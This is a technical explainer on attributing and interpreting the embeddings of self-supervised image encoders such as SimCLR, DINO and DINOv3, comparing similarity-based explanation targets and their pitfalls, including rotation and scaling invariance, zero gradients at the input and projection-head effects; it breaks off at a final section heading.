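# Explaining Self-Supervised Model Representations Without Labels: Similarity-Based Methods and Their Limits

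## What there is to explain when a model outputs no classes

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Many encoders now in use are trained by self-supervised learning, which uses targets made from the data itself instead of human class labels. Developers reuse one encoder for many jobs, such as searching a photo collection, clustering inputs, or training a small classifier on the embeddings.

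Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained an image encoder with 6.7 billion parameters that gives every image an embedding of 4,096 numbers. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), a medical team left that encoder unchanged and trained only a small network of about 2.1 million parameters on its output to classify chest X-rays. Any quirk of the encoder passes into a system like this one, so it matters what the embedding of an X-ray depends on. The usual explanation tools don't answer that directly, because they explain a score for a class and the encoder has no classes. Most work on the problem replaces the class score with some measure of similarity between embeddings.

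### Training without labels

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR, which learns by matching two views of one image. Training takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two altered copies of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder turns each of the $2N$ copies into an embedding, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps the embedding to a shorter vector $z$. For each copy, the task is then to pick out its partner among the other $2N-1$. The loss for partners $i$ and $j$ is

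$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how heavily the closest competitors count. The loss falls as partners come to point the same way and copies of other images point elsewhere. After training, the developers throw the projection head away and keep the encoder.

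Two crops of one photograph usually share a colour distribution, and Chen and colleagues showed that colour histograms alone are enough to tell images apart. They suspected that a network trained with cropping alone uses colour as a shortcut to match crops and learns less about objects. To prevent this, they also distorted the colours. When they raised the strength of the distortion from one eighth to full, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the embeddings rose from 59.6% to 63.2%.

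*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron et al., 2021) describes DINO, which works by self-distillation. Two networks with the same architecture, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of one image. Each produces $K$ positive numbers that sum to one, and training pushes the student's numbers towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights, so only the student is trained directly. Two adjustments to the teacher's output keep the networks from producing the same output for every image. The $K$ outputs resemble class probabilities, but the classes have no names, and $K$ is a design choice (about 256,000 in DINOv3). Here too, the embedding comes from the layer underneath, and it has 384 numbers in the smaller DINO models.

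A masked autoencoder learns to fill in missing parts of its input. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut each image into patches, hid 75% of them at random, ran the encoder on the rest and used a second network, the decoder, to predict the missing pixels. The language model BERT typically hides only 15% of its text, but images need a higher proportion because a single missing patch is easy to predict from its neighbours. The decoder is discarded after training. DINOv3 combines self-distillation with a masking task in which the student predicts features of the hidden patches rather than their pixels.

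Each of these schemes applies its training target to the output of a network stacked on the embedding, and the developers discard that network. No step names any of the numbers in the embedding.

### Attribution needs one number to explain

An attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributed to some output, and the scores together form an attribution map. With a classifier that has outputs for "cat", "dog" and "truck", the user picks one score, such as the one for "cat", and that single number is the explanation target. Saliency, the simplest method, measures how much the target changes when a pixel changes slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up such measurements along a path from a baseline, often a blank image, to the input. SHAP averages the effect of including a feature over many combinations of the other features.

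Several of these methods have a property called completeness, which ties the map to the model's output. If $a_i$ is the score of part $i$ and $a_0$ is a fixed baseline value, then

$$\sum_i a_i = f_{\text{cat}}(x) - a_0 .$$

Suppose the cat score is 0.9 for the photograph and 0.1 for a blank image. The contributions of the photograph's parts then add up to the difference of 0.8, with perhaps 0.6 from the ears, 0.15 from the body and 0.05 from the sofa.

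All of this depends on the user's choice of an output. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) made that dependence explicit. With a classifier the choice is easy, usually the true class or the one with the highest probability. In the paper's example, a model of prostate cancer risk has one output for mortality with treatment and another for mortality without it, and a doctor can ask for an explanation of either, or of the difference between them. An encoder's user has no comparable basis for choosing. Integrated Gradients can map the pixels that raise coordinate 1,317 of a DINOv3 embedding, but it can do the same for each of the other 4,095 coordinates.

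Explaining coordinates one at a time makes sense in some settings. *MEDALLION* (2026) applies attribution to each coordinate of an embedding meant for a two-dimensional plot. Someone reading a scatter plot sees each point's horizontal and vertical position, and may well want to know why a point is on the left.

### A rotation changes every coordinate and no angle

Simple arithmetic shows why training may leave the coordinates themselves arbitrary. This is a more serious problem than missing names, which would matter little if someone could work them out later.

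The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching coordinates and adds the results. A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths, so it ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. For $a=(3,4)$ and $b=(4,3)$, the dot product is $12+12=24$, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is $24/25=0.96$. Doubling $a$ to $(6,8)$ doubles the dot product but does not change the cosine.

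We can now rotate the space so that the new first coordinate is 0.6 times the old first minus 0.8 times the old second, and the new second is 0.8 times the old first plus 0.6 times the old second.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (3, 4) | (−1.4, 4.8) |
| $b$ | (4, 3) | (0, 5) |
| Dot product | 24 | 24 |
| Lengths | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Distance from $a$ to $b$ | 1.41 | 1.41 |

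Every coordinate has changed, but the relations between the vectors have not. With an attribution method such as Integrated Gradients, the new map for the first coordinate is 0.6 times the old first map minus 0.8 times the old second one, so a pixel that used to raise the first coordinate may now lower it. Two encoders could therefore assign the same similarity to every pair of images and still give unrelated coordinate-by-coordinate explanations.

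Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, proved that this freedom exists whenever a loss depends on the embeddings only through pairwise similarities and nothing else constrains them. Rotating an optimal solution then gives another optimal solution, because a rotation matrix $R$ preserves inner products: $(Rf(x))^\top Rf(x') = f(x)^\top f(x')$. SimCLR's loss meets this condition. DINO and the masked autoencoder do not compare pairs in this way, but they have a similar freedom, since the first layer of the discarded network on top can undo a rotation of the embedding and leave the loss unchanged. When Wang and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated single coordinates of an ordinary contrastive encoder, they found both deer and aeroplanes for the same coordinate.

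*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what such a coordinate may contain. It starts from an earlier theorem that, under idealised Gaussian assumptions, an encoder that learns by predicting one embedding from another recovers the hidden variables of a scene exactly, up to an unknown rotation. In the paper's example, a household robot has to slide a cup without moving the knife next to it. The embedding holds both positions in full, but a single coordinate can mix the cup's position with the knife's.

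The loss doesn't fix the axes of a trained encoder, but they may still have meaning, because the network's architecture or the optimiser might favour some axes over others. Google's satellite embeddings offer a test. They represent each ten-metre pixel of the Earth's land surface as a vector of 64 numbers with length 1, so that dot product and cosine similarity are equal. Google warns in its documentation that the 64 axes are "not independently interpretable". In *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence* (2026), researchers at Dartmouth College compared each axis with 26 measured properties across the continental United States, and found that axis A57 has a rank correlation of 0.78 with annual precipitation. This shows that a single axis can carry meaning, but the researchers needed rainfall records to find it, and the correlation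 is not strong enough to equate A57 with rainfall. The model's training targets also included labelled land-cover and crop maps, so it is an imperfect guide to encoders trained without labels.

The axes can also be fixed deliberately. Wang and colleagues ruled out most rotations by forbidding negative coordinates. In the resulting embeddings, about 90% of the coordinates are zero for any one image, and the rest correspond much better to recognisable categories. Zheng and colleagues search for the rotation under which the observations depend on the coordinates as sparsely as possible. They proved that this recovers the individual variables, up to order and sign, if no two variables affect exactly the same set of observations and their effects do not cancel. An auditor cannot assume that either method has been applied to an off-the-shelf encoder.

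### What an auditor may want to know

With coordinates unreliable, explanation has to work with relations between embeddings, or with what other models can do with them. "Explain this encoder" can then mean at least five things, and each calls for a different method:

- **Which parts of this input fix its embedding?** Attribution, with a similarity score as the explanation target in place of a class score.
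- **Which inputs does the model treat as alike?** A search for the nearest embeddings, followed by attribution of the similarity to parts of both inputs.
- **Do two models organise inputs the same way?** Representational similarity analysis (RSA) or centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compare the models' tables of distances or similarities over the same inputs.
- **What information can be read out of the embedding?** A probe, a small model trained with labels to predict a property from frozen embeddings.
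- **What does a later system use?** Attribution on that system's own output, or a change to the embedding to see whether the output moves.

A classifier may not use all the information in the embeddings it receives. For example, a probe might be able to predict from the chest X-ray embeddings which hospital took the image. The disease classifier built on those embeddings may ignore that information, or it may rely on it if one hospital sends in sicker patients. The probe's accuracy would be the same in both cases, so the auditor has to examine the classifier itself. The classifier has named outputs, so ordinary attribution works through the encoder and classifier together. The result applies only to that classifier, because another team's classifier built on the same encoder may use different parts of the embedding.

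Separately trained encoders differ by more than a rotation, so two models cannot be compared simply by rotating one set of embeddings until it matches the other. *DuoJEPA* (2026) reports a test with two independently trained satellite encoders. After the best-fitting rotation, matching embeddings across the encoders found the true partner in 7.1% of cases in one direction and 11.4% in the other, compared with 0.25% by chance. A less restricted linear map raised these rates to 31.7% and 27.8%. The encoders therefore share some structure but are far from identical, and how much they share has to be measured.

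### What "label-free" describes

Crabbé and van der Schaar call their approach label-free. The term accurately describes the explanation target, which is a number computed from embeddings without class labels. It does not mean that the model and its explanation are free of human judgement.

*Position* (Lao, 2026) argues against this wider reading for visual learning in general. People decide which photographs to take and which to include in a dataset. An image search for "cup", for example, returns mostly cups with the handle on the right. People also choose the training objective, which determines what should count as the same. SimCLR-style training assumes that two crops of an image show the same thing, which is reasonable for a portrait of a dog but doubtful for a street scene or a microscope slide. Mirroring an image is harmless for most objects but can reverse the meaning of a road sign.

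DINOv3 was trained without labels, but the choice of images still mattered a great deal. Siméoni and colleagues started with roughly 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and used automatic clustering to select 1.7 billion with balanced coverage. They added images that resembled those in seed datasets chosen for their relevance to later tasks. They also included ImageNet, a standard collection that people had assembled category by category, and used batches from ImageNet alone for 10% of training. In shorter trial runs, a model trained on the full mixture scored 87.0 on a species recognition benchmark, compared with 70.1 for one trained on the raw pool.

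Lao's own evidence on this point is weaker than it looks. A chart shows the accuracy of DINO-family models falling as more generic images are added to the training data, but that accuracy is measured on ImageNet, which favours training on photographs of single centred objects. Lao also considers the objection that every learning system rests on human choices, so the distinction is only semantic, and replies that unavoidable assumptions are all the more worth stating. That seems right as a policy, even if one finds "supervision" too strong a word for photographers' habit of centring their subjects. In the paper's checklist, Lao asks authors to disclose any pre-trained model they rely on, whether they froze or adapted it, the scope of its training data, how they selected data, which alterations the model should ignore, and whether anyone tuned it on the evaluation data.

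Evaluation of self-supervised models usually reintroduces labels explicitly. Chen and colleagues evaluated SimCLR by training a classifier on its embeddings with ImageNet labels, and Caron and colleagues evaluated DINO partly by classifying each image by a vote among the labels of its nearest labelled images.

Explaining a representation through similarity requires additional choices, because similarity is always measured against something. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) describes attribution maps for encoders that embed geographic coordinates, using the similarity between a location and an image as the target. The method needed a neutral reference to subtract as noise. An empty string works for text, but every point on the globe is a real place. The researchers chose the north pole because most training sets have few or no images from there.

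## Choosing the similarity score to explain

The similarity between two embeddings is a single number, so it can replace the missing class score. The user picks a reference embedding, keeps it fixed, and measures how similar $f(\tilde x)$ is to it, where $f$ is the encoder and $\tilde x$ is an altered copy of the input $x$, such as the same photograph with one patch blurred. The user can then apply saliency, Integrated Gradients or SHAP to this similarity, just as they would to a classifier's score for "cat".

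The user still has to choose a reference and decide whether the length of an embedding should affect the similarity score. Different reasonable choices can produce maps in which different parts of an image appear important.

### Similarity to the input's own embedding

Crabbé and van der Schaar derived their target from the case of a classifier. Instead of explaining only the top class, one can make a map for every class and add the maps up, weighting each by the probability of its class. For an encoder, they weight each coordinate's map by the value of that coordinate. A coordinate at zero then contributes nothing and a large one contributes a lot. Taken literally, this would require 4,096 maps for one DINOv3 embedding. But most attribution methods are linear, meaning that the map of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the maps, so one map of the following target is enough:

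$$g_x(\tilde x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, f_j(\tilde x) = f(x)^\top f(\tilde x)$$

The similarity score is the dot product between the embeddings of the original input and its altered copy. Rotating the embedding space does not change this score, so the explanation map stays the same. This avoids the main problem with explaining coordinates one at a time.

Completeness carries over as well. If $b_i$ is the score of part $i$, a linear and complete method gives

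$$\sum_i b_i = g_x(x) - b_0 = \|f(x)\|^2 - b_0 .$$

The scores add up to the squared length of the embedding minus a baseline value $b_0$. For Integrated Gradients, $b_0$ is the dot product between the embeddings of the input and the baseline image. If the input's embedding is $(3,4)$ and a blank baseline image's is $(1,0)$, the scores add up to $25-3=22$. Unlike a difference in probability, this total has no natural unit. An encoder that made every embedding twice as long would give 88 for the same input. The scores can therefore rank the parts of one image, but their totals are not comparable across encoders.

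Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, used cosine similarity to the input's own embedding instead:

$$s_x(\tilde x) = \frac{f(x)^\top f(\tilde x)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|f(\tilde x)\|}$$

This target always equals 1 at the original input. With the same blank image as baseline, Integrated Gradients would distribute $1-0.6=0.4$ among the pixels. Wickstrøm and colleagues preferred cosine for three reasons. Earlier work suggested that an embedding's meaning lies in its direction, not its length. Cosine also has no settings to tune, which helps when there are no labels. Finally, many self-supervised encoders, including SimCLR, use cosine in their training loss, though masked autoencoders do not.

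The claim about length is open to doubt. In *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) trained encoders with SimCLR and a related method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Embeddings of unseen CIFAR-10 images were slightly shorter than those of the training images, and embeddings of images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, were much shorter. The same happened in reverse when they trained on CIFAR-100. They explain that the gradient of cosine similarity is perpendicular to the embedding, so each training step on an embedding lengthens it slightly, just as the hypotenuse of a right triangle is longer than either side. Common kinds of image receive more of these steps. Length therefore tracks how familiar an input is to the encoder, and the cosine target discards that information.

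This result doesn't show that the dot product is the better choice. It concerns the vectors that enter the loss, which in SimCLR come after the projection head, so the embedding that developers keep may behave differently. Masking also makes any image less like the training images, so a drop in length after masking could reflect the grey patch as much as the content under it.

### Similarity to a corpus, compared with a foil

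Both targets ask why an image's embedding is where it is. They cannot address a question such as "Which pixels in this dog photograph make it resemble cat photographs?" Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, introduced a target for such questions and called the method COCOA. The user supplies a corpus, meaning the inputs whose similarity is of interest, and a foil, meaning the inputs to contrast them with. The target is the mean cosine similarity to the corpus minus the mean cosine similarity to the foil:

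$$\gamma(\tilde x) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C} \cos\big(f(\tilde x), f(c)\big) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos\big(f(\tilde x), f(v_i)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the corpus and $v_1,\dots,v_m$ are the foil inputs. Write $\hat f$ for an embedding divided by its own length. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two such vectors, so the sums can move inside:

$$\gamma(\tilde x) = \hat f(\tilde x)^\top d, \qquad d = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\hat f(c) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\hat f(v_i)$$

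The vector $d$, which Lin and colleagues call the contrastive direction, runs from the average foil direction to the average corpus direction. The score measures how far the input's direction extends along $d$. A hundred corpus images and 1,500 foil images thus affect the map only through $d$. Any component the two averages share cancels out, which helps with encoders that give nearly every pair of images a high cosine similarity.

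A version of completeness holds here too. The attributions add up to the input's contrast score minus the baseline image's, and this total can be negative if the input resembles the foil more than the baseline does.

### One embedding, several answers

A made-up photograph of a dog on a beach has the embedding $(3,4)$. Part A is the dog and part B is the sky. Masking the dog changes the embedding to $(3,0)$, and masking the sky changes it to $(0.6, 0.8)$. For the contrast score, the corpus is beach photographs, with direction $(1,0)$, and the foil is dog portraits, with direction $(0,1)$.

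| Target | Original | A masked | B masked | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with own embedding | 25 | 9 | 5 | B |
| Cosine with own embedding | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | A |
| Squared distance from own embedding | 0 | 16 | 16 | Neither |
| Corpus minus foil | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 | A |

Masking the sky shrinks the embedding to a fifth of its length without changing its direction, so cosine similarity stays the same while the dot product falls. Masking the dog turns the embedding by about 53 degrees but leaves it fairly long, so the dot product falls less than it does when the sky is masked.

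With the contrast score, the sign of the change shows which set of images the dog makes the photograph resemble more. Masking the dog raises the score from −0.2 to 1, so the dog was making the photograph less similar to the beach pictures and more similar to the dog portraits. If the user swapped corpus and foil, every sign in that row would flip. The cosine target also picks out the dog, but it doesn't show what the dog makes the photograph similar to.

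The dot product can also miss changes in the embedding. If an alteration moved the embedding to $(-1,7)$, the dot product would stay at 25 even though the direction would have turned by 45 degrees. Squared distance responds to changes in both length and direction, but in this example it cannot distinguish the dog from the sky. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) used squared distance to search for a small set of pixels that keeps an encoder's output close to its original value when distorted or blurred content replaces the rest.

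Each target therefore fits a different question:

- The dot product shows which parts make the embedding reach as far as it does along its current direction.
- Cosine similarity shows which parts keep it pointing that way.
- Squared distance shows which parts hold it at that exact point.
- The contrast score shows which parts pull it towards the corpus rather than the foil.

How the embeddings will be used can often determine which score to explain. An image search that ranks results by cosine similarity gives the same results with or without the sky in this photograph, so the sky's effect on the dot product is irrelevant there. But removing the sky shortens the embedding, which may well change the output of a classifier that takes in raw embeddings.

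The user also has to decide which of the encoder's outputs to compare. A vision transformer, the type of network behind DINOv3, produces one embedding for the whole image and one for each patch. Trędowicz and colleagues changed only the output their procedure was meant to preserve. In their example images, it highlighted different regions of the same photograph depending on whether that output was a class probability, the whole-image embedding or the patch embeddings.

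### The zero-gradient trap

Saliency fails completely when the target is cosine similarity to the input's own embedding. It measures only the first-order effect of small changes to the input, and that effect is zero because the similarity has a smooth maximum at the input itself. For example, a change in the image that turns the embedding by 0.01 radians, or about half a degree, lowers the cosine only from 1 to 0.99995.

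Draganov and colleagues give the general formula. For an embedding $z$ at an angle $\varphi$ to the reference, the gradient of the cosine with respect to $z$ has size

$$\frac{\sin\varphi}{\|z\|} .$$

At the original input the angle is zero, so the gradient with respect to the embedding is zero. Pixels affect the target only through the embedding, so every pixel gets a score of zero whatever the image shows. Plotting tools often stretch a map's values to fill the colour range, so rounding errors can still produce a picture that looks like an explanation.

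The dot product avoids this failure only in part. Crabbé and van der Schaar hold $f(x)$ fixed and differentiate only through the altered copy, which gives

$$\nabla_{\tilde x}\, g_x(\tilde x)\Big|_{\tilde x = x} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla_x \|f(x)\|^2 .$$

The factor of one half appears because the squared length contains $f(x)$ twice and the derivative is taken through only one copy. A plain gradient map of this target therefore shows which pixels would make the embedding longer, but contains no information about its direction. If the encoder gives every embedding a length of 1, as Google's satellite model does, the squared length is constant, so this gradient is zero too. The gradient of squared distance is also zero at the original input, where the distance is at its minimum.

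A contrast score usually has a non-zero gradient, because an input rarely points exactly along $d$. But if the user makes the input itself the only corpus image, to find what distinguishes it from random photographs, the corpus term is at its maximum and adds nothing to the gradient. A plain gradient map then reflects only the foil.

### Ways round the trap

Masking makes large changes to the image instead of tiny ones. RELAX compares the original image's embedding with those of thousands of partly masked copies, and the cosine similarities are generally below 1. However, an encoder may never have been trained on anything like a half-masked photograph. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledged this and reported no effect on their explanations.

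Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, measured how unusual an embedding becomes when part of the image is masked. They made collages of four CIFAR-10 pictures, masked one picture, and computed an out-of-distribution score, on which higher values mean a less typical embedding. With DINOv3, a black square scored 1.50 and heavy blurring 1.28. Leaving the pixels alone and subtracting the matching component from the embedding scored 0.84. Subtraction also scored lower than masking with the other five encoders they tried. The test favours subtraction, because they had learned the components from embeddings of similar collages. Subtracting a component also doesn't by itself show which pixels matter. Still, the results are a reason to check that a map made by masking doesn't depend on the colour or blur of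 the mask.

Integrated Gradients avoids this problem because its path begins at a baseline image. The cosine must rise from its baseline value to 1 along the path, so the gradient cannot be zero throughout. The baseline needs care because cosine similarity is undefined for an embedding of length zero. For models that compare two sentences, *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) subtracts the baseline's embedding from every embedding, which puts the baseline at zero, and replaces cosine with the dot product. The baseline then has a similarity of zero to every sentence, and the attributions sum to the similarity score. However, subtracting a vector changes the angles between embeddings, so the method explains a different score from the cosine that sentence encoders normally use.

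A different reference input also helps. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) explains the cosine between an image and its mirror image to find the evidence that makes an encoder treat the two as the same. It also uses captions as references for CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in one space. A photograph of a koala had a similarity of 0.33 to a matching caption and 0.20 to an unrelated one. Both are far from 1, so the gradient is far from zero. Mirror images are riskier because developers often train encoders to ignore mirroring, and if they succeed, the cosine is close to 1. By the formula above, the gradient at a cosine of 0.999 is about 19 times weaker than at 0.5, for embeddings of the same length.

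HiLRP has a second difficulty with cosine. It is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass the score back through the network one layer at a time and are designed to keep the total constant. In the simplest version, each coordinate of the embedding receives its value multiplied by its gradient. For example, the embedding $(3,4)$ and the reference $(4,3)$ have a cosine of 0.96. The gradient is $(0.0448, -0.0336)$, so the coordinates receive 0.1344 and −0.1344, which add up to zero instead of 0.96. The total is zero for any reference, because lengthening an embedding doesn't change its cosine with the reference.

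Nishankar and colleagues solve this by detaching the normaliser, which means treating the two lengths in the denominator as constants. The gradient becomes $(0.16, 0.12)$, and each coordinate receives 0.48, which gives the correct total of 0.96. But with a constant denominator, this is only a rescaled gradient of the dot product, so it again reflects changes in the embedding's length. If the reference is the input's own embedding, the gradient again shows only what would lengthen that embedding.

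In the arithmetic above, the second coordinate is large in both vectors, yet its gradient is −0.0336. The gradient is negative because that coordinate already makes up a larger share of the input than of the reference. *GAM* (2021) links such negative gradients to the poor performance on cosine similarity of Grad-CAM, a method that weights a network's internal feature maps by their gradients. When features cannot be negative, the dot product never has negative gradients but the cosine can, and these may hide regions that matter. A later variant, Grad-CAM++, failed on the dot product instead, so users have to choose the similarity score and the attribution method together.

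Another way to avoid a zero is to average the gradients of all coordinates, as Wickstrøm and colleagues did for the gradient methods they compared with RELAX. The average is the gradient of a dot product with a vector of equal numbers, and the direction of that vector has no particular meaning when the axes are arbitrary. Under the rotation in the previous section, the average coordinate of $(3,4)$ falls from 3.5 to 1.7. RELAX's advantage in that comparison is therefore weak evidence against gradients of a well-chosen similarity score.

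### Picking the corpus and the foil

Lin and colleagues usually drew 100 corpus images from a single class and chose the foil at random from the training set. Selecting a corpus by class requires labels, but far fewer than training a classifier would. The team also tried corpora of 1, 5, 20, 50, 100 and 200 images. A single image could give usable maps, and results were similar from 20 images upwards.

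They set the size of the foil with a concentration bound, a formula for how many random samples bring an average close to its true value. If no embedding has negative coordinates, every cosine lies between 0 and 1, and the estimated contrast score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} .$$

For an error of 0.05 and a 1% chance of exceeding it, this gives 1,060 samples. Lin and colleagues used 1,500. Most vision transformers produce representations with negative coordinates, so the cosine can range from −1 to 1, which requires four times as many samples, about 4,240.

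The bound seems conservative in practice. With 100 foil images, it cannot guarantee an error below about 0.16, yet COCOA's test results changed little as the foil varied from 100 to 5,000 images. This is probably because every altered copy of an image is compared with the same foil, so much of the sampling error shifts all their scores together and does not affect the ranking of pixels.

The contents of the corpus and foil matter more than their size. A random foil shows what makes an image resemble the corpus rather than a typical image. It will contain some images of the corpus class, but this does little harm because if a tenth of the foil resembles the corpus, $d$ becomes about 10% shorter and keeps its direction. A specific foil gives a narrower comparison. Lin and colleagues did this with CLIP, using captions in place of images. Contrasting "mountain" with "clouds" highlighted the mountain,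 and swapping the two captions highlighted the clouds. The map for similarity to the image's own embedding had spread across both.

Every difference between corpus and foil enters $d$, whether or not the user intended it. Suppose an auditor wants to know which pixels make a chest X-ray look like it came from a particular hospital. The auditor uses that hospital's images as the corpus and another hospital's as the foil. If the first hospital has sicker patients, $d$ mixes signs of the hospital with signs of disease. The auditor would first need to match the two sets for illness.

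The contrast score can also obscure the effect of a small group in a mixed corpus. Lin and colleagues proved that the score for a corpus made of several groups is the average of the groups' scores, weighted by their size. With 90 photographs of dogs and 10 of wolves, the wolves' score gets only a tenth of the weight. Computing a separate score for each group avoids this problem.

COCOA's explanations are also limited by how well the encoder represents the corpus. The method returns a map even if the encoder never learned what the corpus images have in common. Lin and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation and recommend first checking that the embeddings contain any information about the corpus.

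## When cosine similarity does not measure likeness

Stretching the embedding space along one axis, unlike rotating it, changes the cosines between embeddings. Some training objectives give the same loss whether or not the space is stretched. Under such an objective, the cosine between two embeddings depends partly on a scaling that the objective does not determine.

### Stretching one dimension

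Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) demonstrated the problem in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They studied matrix factorisation, a simple kind of recommender model that gives each user and each item a vector and predicts the user's interest in the item from their dot product. Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0), and a user has (2, 1). We can multiply the second coordinate of every item by ten and divide the second coordinate of every user by ten, or do the reverse:

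| | Original | Items stretched | Items shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | (1, 1) and (1, 0) | (1, 10) and (1, 0) | (1, 0.1) and (1, 0) |
| User | (2, 1) | (2, 0.1) | (2, 10) |
| Predicted interest | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| Cosine between items | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.995 |

The predictions are identical, but the items are nearly unrelated in one version and nearly the same in another.

Training normally adds a penalty on large values to limit overfitting, and the form of the penalty decides whether this freedom survives. Let $X$ be the table of which users consumed which items. The rows of a matrix $B$ are the item vectors, and a user's vector is the sum of the rows of a second matrix $A$ for the items that user consumed. One common objective is

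$$\min_{A,B}\; \|X - XAB^\top\|^2 + \lambda\,\|AB^\top\|^2 .$$

The loss depends on $A$ and $B$ only through the product $AB^\top$. Replacing $A$ with $AD$ and $B$ with $BD^{-1}$, for any diagonal matrix $D$ with no zeros on its diagonal, does not change this product, so the loss is the same for every such scaling. When the model has as many dimensions as items, one of these scalings makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero.

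The other common penalty, $\lambda(\|XA\|^2 + \|B\|^2)$, acts on users and items separately. If the users' squared coordinates in one dimension sum to $p$ and the items' to $q$, stretching the items by a factor $s$ changes that dimension's penalty to $p/s^2 + q s^2$. This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which fixes the scale and makes the cosines unique. But this scale is chosen to keep the coordinates small, without regard to which items are alike, and Steck and colleagues left open whether the resulting cosines are good ones.

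They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters. Three reasonable scalings of the first model and the unique solution of the second gave visibly different cosine similarities between items from the same data.

Steck and colleagues expected deep networks to have similar or worse problems but did not test any. The algebra carries over to any network with a linear layer on top of the embedding, because that layer can undo a stretch as easily as a rotation. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) restates a theorem about models that turn dot products into probabilities with a softmax. If the labels are diverse enough, two such models with identical probabilities have embeddings related by an invertible linear map, which may stretch as well as rotate. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs a pair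 of models whose probabilities are close but whose embeddings are not related by any such map.

### Training with a cosine loss

One remedy is to train on the cosine itself. Bouhsine (2026) argues in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the training objective causes the problem. Forcing every item vector to have length 1 during training rules out the tenfold stretch, which would turn (0.71, 0.71) into (0.71, 7.1), a vector of length about 7.1. Bouhsine concedes that normalising after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretch has already changed the vectors' directions.

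The proof has a gap, because rescaling coordinates can change the cosine between two items without changing their lengths. The items (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) both have length 1, and their cosine is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by $\sqrt{1.5}$ and the second by $\sqrt{0.5}$ keeps both lengths at 1 but raises the cosine to 0.5. Such a rescaling preserves lengths only for items in special positions, so it can't do so for a large collection scattered in many directions.

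A bigger difficulty is that the loss often applies to a different layer from the one people use. Bouhsine lists SimCLR among the safe methods, but SimCLR's loss applies to the output of a projection head that is discarded after training. *Radial Basis Function Networks as Projection Heads in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes the same arrangement in five standard training frameworks.

Chaudhry (2026), in *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, works out what this does to similarity. If the head is a matrix $W$, the dot product that enters the loss is

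$$(Wz)^\top (Wz') = z^\top (W^\top W)\, z' ,$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings that developers keep. A head that multiplies the second coordinate by ten would give the loss a cosine of 0.10 for (1, 1) and (1, 0), while a user of the encoder would compute 0.71. The usual heads are nonlinear, so they distort different regions of the space differently.

Chaudhry compared cosine similarity before and after the head in published encoders whose developers had also released the head. The cosine between rotated copies of an image was 0.34 higher after the head than before it in a DINO vision transformer, and 0.37 lower in an encoder trained with VICReg, a method that penalises correlated coordinates. In a separate test on a small SimCLR network whose training included rotated images, a probe could predict the angle of rotation with 52% accuracy from the kept embedding and 38% from the head's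 output, so the kept embedding held more of the rotation information that the loss was meant to suppress. The two layers were still related, since in both, images of different classes were at least twice as far apart as rotated copies of one image.

Researchers routinely compute cosines at the earlier layer. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compares encoders by the cosine between the embeddings of an image and its rotated copy, and finds that it falls most steeply for DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. DINOv2's loss doesn't act directly on these embeddings, so the size of the fall may depend partly on how they happen to be scaled.

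Even when the angles between embeddings are well determined, cosine similarity measures only the kind of likeness that training rewarded. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) collected image pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in CLIP and below 0.5 in DINO, and pairs with the opposite pattern. The pairs with high similarity in CLIP showed the same kind of object or contained similar text, while those with high similarity in DINO looked alike.

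### Crowded embeddings

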